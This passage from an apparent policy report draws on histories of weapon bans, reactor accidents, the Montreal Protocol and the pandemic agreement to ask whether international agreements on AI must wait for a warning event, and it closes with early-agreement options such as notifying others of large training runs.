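The Environmental Modification Convention also came after weather modification had been used in war. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and its neighbours to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Nobody established how much extra rain fell. After journalists exposed the operation, the United States renounced hostile use of the environment and the Senate called for a treaty. The Soviet Union proposed its own text in 1974, and a year later the two governments presented identical drafts.

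In the Environmental Modification Convention, states agreed not to fight by changing the environment in ways that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) notes that any one of these three kinds of effect is enough for a breach. But the convention protects only states that have joined it, and by 2015 only 77 had ratified it. France and Israel had not.

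Scharre and Lamberth also count this convention as a success, because no army has built such weapons and they think some would have been useful. But the useful weapons may not be the feasible ones. The convention came after the United States had already tried cloud seeding, with doubtful results. Nobody knew how to steer a hurricane at an enemy or set off an earthquake on demand, and nobody does now, so the convention has not been tested against those techniques.

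### The ban on blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers for decades to measure distances and mark targets. A stronger beam can silently burn the retina of anyone who looks towards it, even from far away, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Watts quotes a researcher, blinded in one eye by a laboratory accident, who heard a popping sound from the back of the eyeball before blood blocked their vision.

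Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Other states rejected it when they negotiated the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. As a framework convention, the CCW sets out procedures and leaves limits on particular weapons to separate protocols, so states could return to the subject later.

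Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at an international conference of the Red Cross. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought blinding lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, took part in much of what followed.

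The ICRC began to watch military journals for signs of the weapons. Having found some, it held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991:

- In June 1989 laser engineers, soldiers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity and whether they would really blind people.
- In mid-1990 a smaller group studied the technology and its effects on the eye.
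- In November 1990 surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. The ICRC called this meeting because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead.
- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, considered the law and the policy with six of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but most of them favoured a new CCW protocol.

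The experts' findings alone did not persuade governments to ban blinding lasers. Officials accepted that the law should protect civilians, but many found it odd to limit what one soldier could do to another in battle. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy site, later complained similarly that the law forbids lasers designed to blind but allows lasers designed to kill. The ICRC answered that blindness is an unusually severe and permanent disability. Its experts also expected the weapons to be small and cheap enough to spread to terrorists and repressive governments.

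The opportunity for a protocol on lasers came from public anger about land mines, which led France to ask in 1993 for a conference to review the CCW. Most governments wanted to focus on mines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept a new protocol possible. The conference would probably decide by consensus, which would let any one state block a decision. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed having one at all.

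By then the ICRC had started a public campaign. A bound volume of expert reports was little use for this, so in September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and several veterans' groups backed a ban. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity added calls for a ban to their resolutions on land mines.

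### 1995: the weapons arrive

In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines. In its leaflet, the company wrote that a major use of the device was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was meanwhile preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. The army said its purpose was to find and disrupt enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer believe that the weapons were far off.

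Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported laser weapon research programmes in eight countries. The United States had spent over $400 million, by some estimates, without fully fielding any system. It had sent two of its lasers to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops did not use them. In 1995 the US army planned to buy about 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers under a $275 million programme.

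Human Rights Watch had first published details of ten American programmes that May. Its report and further approaches from the ICRC led the Pentagon to review its policy. Three members of Congress had already asked for a ban, and in July 51 senators and representatives signed a letter supporting one. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser. The next day the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and would support negotiations to ban them.

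Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded it to save every existing programme. It was wrong about at least one, because on 5 October, during the negotiations in Vienna, the Pentagon told the army to stop work on the rifle-mounted laser.

### A narrow text

Delegates at the Vienna conference discussed the laser protocol in four half-day sessions. The hardest question was how to forbid blinding without forbidding range-finders, which can blind people by accident. Britain and the United States feared their soldiers would face war-crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. A German delegate replied that delegates should worry about the victims rather than potential war criminals. The compromise put the duty on governments, which must take "all feasible precautions", including training,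 to avoid blinding people.

Delegates also disagreed about which lasers to ban. The United States wanted the words "specifically designed", which it said would cover a laser with several functions if one of them was to blind. France thought the words would cover only lasers with no other function, and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged delegates to write the American explanation into the text. They did, and the protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

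Blindness was hard to define because the usual test measures blur, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. The ICRC brought a specialist, Professor Marshall, to Vienna to explain this. He recommended defining blindness by what the victim could no longer do. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed one. The final text includes both a description and a figure, vision worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a person with normal vision sees at 200.

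In the protocol on blinding laser weapons, states agreed not to use the weapons or transfer them to anyone. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The protocol protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses. Human Rights Watch had objected to this limit before the conference, because a beam aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the glass. Doswald-Beck argued that deliberately blinding someone through binoculars would still be unlawful, because the protocol excuses only incidental harm.

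The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, although its talks on land mines had broken down. The protocol took effect in July 1998, and 104 states had joined by 2015. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reported that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its product from sale.

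### How good a precedent?

Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. This overlooks the gas shells that governments banned in 1899, and armies may have used lasers in battle before 1995. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported the ICRC's account of an American soldier in the Gulf War who was looking through a range-finder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. American military intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. If these reports are right, there had been a few victims, but the agreement still counts as early because the ICRC wanted to prevent the blinding of thousands of soldiers, which had not happened.

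The evidence that the campaign restrained states is fairly good. The Pentagon cancelled a weapon it had been buying five weeks earlier, even though it could have argued that the text allowed the weapon as a device for use against optics. It said the cancellation was part of an effort to stop the weapon from spreading. However, the programme had struggled for years with cost, weight and reliability, and might have been cancelled anyway.

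The protocol is also a weaker precedent because governments could have tried again if the ban had failed. Mass blinding would have been terrible for the victims, but it would not have been a disaster that later policy could not repair.

### What successful bans have in common

Crootof and Watts, both law professors, each compared past attempts to limit weapons and listed the traits of those that worked. Watts lists six: the weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how far it upsets the balance of power, and its notoriety. Crootof lists eight, including whether other weapons could do the same job and how clear the ban is. Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and reduced them to whether states want the limit and whether they could make it work.

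Whether armies want a weapon depends most on its military value. Watts distinguishes weapons that win wars from weapons that reach an enemy whom nothing else can reach. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can reach soldiers in bunkers, and armies have kept them despite the suffering they cause. A blinding laser, by contrast, has to be pointed straight at its target, like a rifle. Crootof adds that an army could often get the same result with a laser that dazzles temporarily, as American forces did in Iraq. However, a beam that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

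Perceived horror, by contrast, favors a ban. A weapon can seem horrific because of the injuries it causes, the danger it poses to civilians, or the risk that it will set off a war or an arms race. Watts finds that states are more willing to ban weapons that cause wounds army doctors cannot treat. For example, they have banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays and lasers designed to blind, which burn the retina beyond surgical repair. Publicity can make a weapon more notorious, but Crootof considers public opinion far from decisive.

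Four things affect whether a limit would work:

- **Clarity.** Soldiers and their enemies must both know what is forbidden. Scharre and Lamberth advise drafters of early bans to describe a weapon's purpose instead of its technical details, which will change. The Vienna delegates did this, at the price of arguments about what a laser is "designed" for.
- **Ability to comply.** Armies could go on using range-finders under the laser protocol, whereas submarine crews could not follow their rules without putting themselves in danger.
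- **Verification.** States need some way to notice cheating, though not always inspectors. An army whose soldiers were being blinded would soon hear about it from its own hospitals, but it would not learn of a rival's hidden germ laboratory. This makes bans on use easier to check than bans on possession.
- **Number of states.** The fewer that need to agree, the better. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and the United States withdrew thirty years later because of missiles in other countries.

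The scholars are less sure whether novelty makes a weapon easier to ban. Watts finds a mixed record. Crootof thinks a familiar weapon is easier to ban because states know what they are giving up. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a new weapon has fewer defenders inside the armed forces. These views are compatible if the best time for a ban is after experts understand a weapon and before armies depend on it. Collingridge's dilemma implies this period may be short or may not exist. It did exist for lasers, partly because the ICRC paid for early work to understand them.

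These lists explain past outcomes better than they predict new ones. They are based on a few dozen cases, so it is unsurprising that they fit those cases. When Crootof combined her list with Watts's, she had twelve factors, enough to explain almost any outcome. She concluded that only one of them, the interest of campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Some bans also succeed unexpectedly. Armies, for example, have mostly obeyed the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, even though police forces prefer these bullets because they stop people more reliably.

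### Do states give up only what they do not want?

Several of these treaties fit the sceptic's view that bans succeed when no powerful state wants the weapon. Nobody needed missiles on the seabed, and Nixon had already decided against biological weapons. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that blinding lasers had very limited military use, though it was campaigning for a ban and so had a motive to reach that conclusion. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett 2025), a study based partly on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts, lists weapons that are becoming militarily obsolete among the areas where arms control has succeeded.

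Scharre and Lamberth reply that this is too simple, because states have also held back from using weapons that work. Gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim, yet most armies have given it up. But fear of retaliation is again much of the reason. Syria's government used gas on its own people, who could not retaliate.

The objection is also mistaken because a state can want a weapon without wanting its rival to have it. Suppose two rivals each value being the only one with a new weapon at 3, being the only one without it at −4, both having it at −1, and neither having it at 0. Each is better off building the weapon whatever the other does, so both build it and end up at −1. A treaty that held would leave both at 0, so each would gain from it even though each wants the weapon. If the weapon were not worth building even for a sole owner, neither would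 build it and the treaty would change nothing.

Seabed missiles look like the second kind of weapon. Blinding lasers were probably closer to the first, since eight countries were working on them. The experts who met in 1991 warned that rich countries could keep the weapon to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, credits this argument with helping to convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

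Project Ploughshares notes that negotiations can lower a weapon's value, as happened with land mines, which many armies once thought indispensable. The United States reversed its position on lasers in less than a year. In that time, the weapon had become embarrassing and Norinco had shown that others would soon sell it, but nobody had discovered a new technical fault.

The Soviet germ programme is the hardest case for these replies, because a major power wanted the weapon, signed the treaty anyway, and kept building it. In the example with two rivals, a state that can cheat undetected gets 3 instead of 0. An agreement on a weapon that states want therefore needs a way to detect cheating. The only one of the six treaties with thorough inspections covers a continent where there was little to hide. None of the six shows rival powers verifiably giving up a weapon they expected would win wars.

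A lack of interest in a weapon can be a reason to negotiate early, because states may become interested later, as they did with bombing from balloons. Unlike the balloon ban of 1899, the Outer Space Treaty has no expiry date, and a party must give a year's notice before leaving. Russia may want a nuclear weapon in orbit more today than the Soviet Union did in 1967, but to put one there it would have to withdraw from the treaty publicly or break it.

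## Whether a disaster must come first

Sweden argued on and off for more than twenty years that governments should ban blinding lasers. Norinco then put one on sale, and the ban followed within months. This may suggest that governments must see a danger before they act on it. Some people who worry about AI have hoped for an accident. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, said "I hope something bad happens", so long as AI had undeniably caused it. The remark appears in an essay on warning events and treaties from theoptionspace, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics.

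The belief that a disaster must come first is false if taken literally. States agreed on the Outer Space Treaty, for example, before anyone had fought a war from orbit. It is more plausible that a warning event greatly improves the odds of an agreement. If so, it matters why some events lead to treaties and others, including some terrible ones, do not.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that three things must come together for governments to change policy. People must recognise a problem, often because of a shocking event or statistic. Experts must already have a workable solution. And the politics must be favourable, because the public mood has shifted, new leaders have taken office or interest groups support the change. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Someone still has to use it, and Kingdon called the people who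 do so "policy entrepreneurs". They keep a proposal ready and present it as a solution to the problem when the window opens.

On this account, an accident supplies the problem and at most some of the politics, but not a proposal. If nobody has a proposal ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

Kingdon was explaining the United States government, but an international agreement needs windows to open in several capitals at once, which is much harder. Suppose three governments must all agree, and each is receptive to the proposal in one year out of five. If each government's receptiveness is independent of the others', all three will be receptive in the same year about once in 125 years. An event that alarms all of them at the same time removes most of this difficulty. This is probably the best reason to think that warning events matter even more in diplomacy than in domestic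 politics. It also implies that an event that alarms only one country should do little to bring about a treaty.

### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Twelve days earlier, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up.

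In the United States, a presidential commission's report led to reforms in training and emergency planning. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors compared plants with one another and shamed the poor performers. Other governments sent observers, asked for the American reports and reviewed their own plants. None of this led to a treaty. Foreign officials saw the accident as an American failure that Americans could fix. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reassessed its safety codes but left them voluntary, and in 1982 it began sending teams to review plants whose governments invited them.

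The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was different because the fallout crossed borders. Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected it two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after pressure from Sweden. The authorities first evacuated about 116,000 people, and another 210,000 had to resettle later. Within five months of the explosion, states had agreed on two binding conventions. One obliges a state to notify others early of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other provides for assistance.

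theoptionspace attributes this speed largely to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so no Western government had to persuade it to attend a new forum, and the agency's staff included both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. By comparison, the treaty banning land mines took 14 months even on a deliberately fast track. The Soviet leadership's new policy of openness also helped.

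But the two conventions were fairly easy to accept. They deal with what governments do after an accident, and neither would have prevented the explosion. They also involved little trade-off between transparency and security, since a state that reports a radioactive cloud reveals little that its neighbours' instruments would not soon detect. Chernobyl shows that a disaster can quickly lead to binding law that requires little of states, but it is weaker evidence that a disaster would quickly lead to limits on a technology they value.

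Three Mile Island did not produce an international agreement, but it led to the American institute's system of peer reviews. That system was already available when Chernobyl created an opportunity for international action seven years later, and plant operators from many countries copied it when they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1985

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics because the chemicals are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, suggested in *Nature* that this stability was a danger. Nothing destroys CFCs in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A year earlier, two other scientists had worked out that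 chlorine there could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland warned that losing a tenth of the ozone layer could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone.

This was a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any loss. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes the aerosol industry's response as vicious. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB. American consumers began to boycott spray cans anyway, and several companies found that they could sell alternatives. In 1978 the United States banned non-essential aerosol uses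 of CFCs, and Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans. These governments acted on theory alone, but the use they restricted was cheap to replace.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for research on the ozone layer in 1977 and decided in 1981 to prepare a convention. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and a few others wanted controls, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed them. On 22 March 1985 the negotiators adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its parties to research, monitoring and the exchange of information. It set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex. Many people were disappointed, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But the governments that wanted controls had won an important commitment that UNEP would hold technical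 workshops and reopen talks on a protocol, aiming to finish within two years.

### The hole, the industry and the protocol

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the convention, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. They blamed CFCs, but their evidence did not establish the cause. Scientists argued about it for more than two years afterward, though some later accounts, such as the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), treat the cause as known from the time of the report.

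The paper attracted little notice at first. Its graph showed a decline in ozone above a single station. NASA then turned satellite measurements into maps of the whole southern hemisphere, in vivid colours that made the loss look like a hole the size of a continent, and the *New York Times* printed one on 7 November 1985. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, trace how these maps spread through television, Senate hearings and scientific reports. Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, did much to circulate them. He also chaired the first international assessment of the ozone layer, which involved about 150 scientists of several nationalities and was published in 1986. Earlier assessments had been national, so opponents in other countries could dismiss them more easily.

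Industry changed its position before the formal talks began. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had led the opposition to further controls until 1985, according to Smith (1998). In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls. On 26 September DuPont issued a statement supporting a worldwide limit on emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard, but CFC production was growing again after a decade below its 1974 peak, and the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their current level. DuPont had also concluded that the science might take decades to settle.

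DuPont also had commercial reasons. It had patented a process for making the leading CFC substitute in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, and American firms had already lost their aerosol market while European rivals kept theirs. Maxwell (1997) describes the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". DuPont said that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise the substitutes, and that with such a reason they would take roughly five years. This does not support theoptionspace's claim that the company had developed profitable alternatives by this time. The substitutes still needed development, and they became profitable because governments agreed to restrict CFCs.

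Formal negotiations on a protocol opened in December 1986. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, described them in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Company executives often sat on European delegations, and the Americans once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Officials in Washington who opposed controls argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped persuade President Reagan to back a strong treaty. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit for the treaty's timing and strictness to an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials that influenced both the US government and DuPont.

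Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required a 50% cut in CFC production over about a decade and took effect on 1 January 1989.

### What the signatories knew

The delegates had little evidence to go on. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. The Antarctic hole was real, but it did not fit the models, and most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. But in July 1987 a team from the State University of New York wrote that there was "little doubt" that chlorine was directly involved. An expedition was gathering the decisive measurements in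 Antarctica while the delegates met in Montreal, but its first results came out on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

American negotiators had insisted on leaving the ozone hole out of the talks because contradictory findings from Antarctica might wreck the negotiations. Watson showed delegates pictures of the hole anyway. One delegate compared the exclusion to a judge telling a jury to disregard a remark: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain."

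Whether Montreal was an early agreement depends on how one treats the picture of the ozone hole. Benedick is sure that it was, and in January 1988 he wrote a newspaper article called "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster". As a chief negotiator he has reason to think well of the treaty, but the dates mostly support him. Governments wanted to prevent widespread skin cancer and crop damage, and neither had occurred. The aerosol bans, the Vienna Convention and the two-year timetable for a protocol all came before the British paper on the hole, so the hole cannot have started the process.

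The discovery of the ozone hole may well have made the Montreal Protocol stronger. Watson thought that images of the hole particularly affected the European delegates, who had been the main opponents of controls. Nobody can say what those delegates would have accepted without the images. In this report's terms, Montreal is therefore an early agreement helped by a warning event.

The treaty also did not go far enough. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% since 1969 over some densely populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and conclusively linked the Antarctic losses to CFCs. About a week later DuPont called for a total phase-out, three weeks after its chairman had declined to stop making the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont estimated that the rate of ozone destruction could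 more than double over the next century under the treaty as signed. Governments had agreed to halve CFC production on the basis of a theory, but they needed proof of damage before they would end it.

### A pandemic and an unfinished agreement

The size of a disaster does not decide how governments respond. COVID-19 killed millions of people and reached every country, after two smaller outbreaks had shown what might happen, yet it did not produce the strongest international agreement. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations to strengthen the duty to report outbreaks. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

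The WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted what the WHO calls the world's first pandemic agreement. The United States did not take part, and the text gives nobody the power to enforce it. The members left the hardest part for an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under this system, a country that found a dangerous pathogen would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences, and receive a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies developed from them.

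WHO members have still not agreed on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), and the agreement cannot operate without it. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that when the ninth round of talks opened in November, African countries insisted on giving access and benefits equal weight. They wanted countries or regional bodies to keep the pathogen data, and manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using it. In response to those who think manufacturers could get the sequences anyway, Pakistan's delegate argued that countries share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. The November round ended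 without an agreed text, and the members now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

The pandemic probably made this dispute worse. Rich countries bought a disproportionate share of the vaccines, and COVAX, the scheme meant to distribute them fairly, fell short of its goals. Governments that had waited for doses came to the talks wanting guarantees. A disaster can convince everyone that there is a problem and also make them angrier with one another.

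### Five conditions for a treaty

| Event | Harm | Body already in place | Time from event to agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island (1979) | Very little radiation, in one country | IAEA | No agreement | American reforms and voluntary reviews abroad |
| Chernobyl (1986) | Fallout across Europe, over 300,000 people moved | IAEA | 5 months | Two binding conventions on notification and assistance |
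| Ozone hole (reported 1985) | Severe seasonal loss over Antarctica, with no proven harm to people | UNEP | 28 months | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
| COVID-19 (from 2019) | Millions of deaths worldwide | WHO | Over 5 years | Agreement adopted but not operating |

The amount of harm does not predict the result. The treaty that restricted a valuable technology most followed the event with the fewest victims. theoptionspace compares the same four cases and proposes that a warning event is more likely to lead to an agreement under five conditions:

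- An existing institution has the expertise to draft a treaty and the standing to bring states together.
- The evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main states' political incentives are aligned.
- A technical or policy solution is available.

These are roughly Kingdon's three requirements, adapted to diplomacy. Many governments recognise a problem when its causes are clear and its harm crosses borders. Institutions help to prepare a solution in advance and keep the parties talking.

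Three Mile Island did not cause cross-border harm, while Chernobyl met all five conditions. With COVID-19, states disagreed about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and relations between the United States and China were poor. The essay puts particular weight on the dispute over the origin. That emphasis seems doubtful for the pandemic agreement, because a dispute over vaccines and data is delaying the annex, and it would exist even if everyone agreed on the origin.

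The ozone case fits the list badly. States signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists agreed on what had caused the ozone hole, and before anyone could show that it had harmed people. So clear attribution can't be necessary, at least when a respected body of scientists has a plausible theory and the remedy is affordable. It may matter more when a single state is accused, since a government asked to accept blame will look for any doubt about the evidence.

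Aligned politics is hard to recognise in advance. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, and Benedick recalls that few gamblers would have bet on a treaty. Anyone applying the five conditions in 1985 might reasonably have marked the politics as unfavourable. If people can tell that incentives were aligned only after states have signed, the condition doesn't help predict whether states will reach an agreement.

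Four cases are too few to settle the matter, because five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. The essay chose cases that people often cite in debates about AI, and all of them include a warning event, so they cannot show how states behave without one. The scoring is also debatable. The essay does not count the 2005 health regulations as a new treaty, but they are legally binding, and counting them would add SARS to the successes. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, perhaps because less of the harm crossed borders or because the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gaps. The essay itself calls its list a rough map and not a predictive model.

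The finding about institutions is the most useful because governments can arrange institutions beforehand, unlike an accident that crosses borders. States can set up a forum, agree on who will assess the evidence and start drafting an agreement. Three Mile Island and COVID-19 both show, however, that having institutions in place is not sufficient.

### The case against waiting

Governments that wait for a warning event assume that one will come, that it will be smaller than the disaster, and that they will understand it. The history of the ozone layer gives little support to any of these assumptions. Chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone. Past that point, the ozone collapsed each spring. Benedick concluded that nature does not always give convenient early signals. People were lucky that the first threshold they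 crossed was above an almost empty continent. An engineered pathogen might go unnoticed until it had caused a pandemic.

Even specialists can miss a clear warning. Antarctic stations recorded an ozone loss of about 20% in 1981, but nobody published it at the time. Japanese scientists reported low readings in 1984 without recognizing their significance. American and Japanese satellites had also measured the collapse, but their computers were programmed to discard values so far below the models' predictions. The British team hesitated to publish because its figures seemed too extreme to believe. Politicians watching an ambiguous failure in a technology they barely understand are unlikely to do better than specialists who were already looking in the right place. According to the essay, the causes of an AI accident will probably be especially hard to untangle.

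A warning event can also mislead people by looking worse than it was. Three Mile Island did almost no radiological harm, but utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the following years, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. If coal plants supplied some of the missing electricity, the reaction may have hurt more people than the accident. Rules written in a hurry after a frightening accident tend to focus on that accident, and if Collingridge is right about entrenchment, they will be hard to undo.

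The most serious danger is that the disaster speeds up a race. Hiroshima showed everyone the power of nuclear weapons and made radical ideas respectable. In 1946 American officials proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and reactors. The excerpts in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describe wide but brief support for such schemes. The bombing had also revealed the American programme's greatest secret, that a bomb could be made at all, and it showed other governments why they might want one despite the danger.

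Chernobyl did not make other governments want what the Soviet Union had. An accident mostly hurts the people who own the technology or live near it, so it gives rivals little reason to copy them, whereas a demonstration of power gives rivals a reason to build the same thing. Norinco's laser is a partial exception, since it helped the campaign for a ban, but armies had never expected blinding lasers to win wars. If a technology might be decisive, the event that finally convinces governments of the danger could also convince them that they must not come second.

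Governments should still respond to warning events when they come, and trying early does not usually rule out trying again later. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a smaller event precedes the disaster, and a 30% chance that governments then reach an adequate agreement in time. Waiting for the smaller event would have an 18% chance of success. If an attempt without such an event has only a 10% chance, governments that try first and fall back on waiting have about a 26% chance (10% plus 90% of 18%). In this example, waiting is better only if a failed early attempt cuts the later chance by at least about half.

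An early attempt that falls short might do that much damage if the experts behind it came to look like alarmists, but it can also leave something useful behind. If it left a forum and a draft that raised the chance of a good response to a warning event from 30% to 50%, the overall chance of success would be 37%. The Vienna Convention was a disappointment, but it left UNEP with a mandate to negotiate and a deadline, both already in place when the British paper appeared eight weeks later.

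## What can be agreed while a technology is still poorly understood

Detailed limits are hard to write for a technology that does not yet exist, but drafters can still write sensible rules by allowing for what they do not know. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", so its wording still fitted when aeroplanes arrived. The gas declaration of the same year was more precise, and its wording held up less well because it covered only projectiles.

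Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that trying to remove every ambiguity from a rule can make it harder to apply to new technologies. Canfil distinguishes "divergent" flexibility, which leads states to argue about what a rule covers, from "convergent" flexibility, which does not. The phrase about balloons looks convergent, because no government could easily have denied that a bomber was a similar method.

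Governments that know very little about a technology can still agree to study it together, or to warn one another before they use it. The objection also overlooks these agreements by assuming that every agreement must set limits.

### Six forms of early agreement

The weakest commitment governments can make is a **shared scientific assessment**. They need to know only that a technology might be dangerous and who is competent to study it. The international ozone assessment of 1986 worked this way. So did the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that states later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, though he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. If the technology turns out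 not to be dangerous, governments lose only what they spent on salaries and travel. The study could do harm, however, if it taught people how to make something dangerous or evade a control. For sensitive tests of evasion, Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions but keep its methods confidential.

Under a **notification duty**, a state must tell others before it does something. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes one such proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the American nuclear weapons agency. The United States and Russia would exchange ten-year plans for their missile defences, update them annually and give perhaps three years' notice of any change, but neither would have to build fewer interceptors.

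Daley works through a similar duty for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above an agreed size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. The duty would depend only on the size of the run, which can be measured, so the two governments wouldn't need to predict what the finished model could do. If the danger proved unreal, they would have done some unnecessary paperwork and exposed some secrets.

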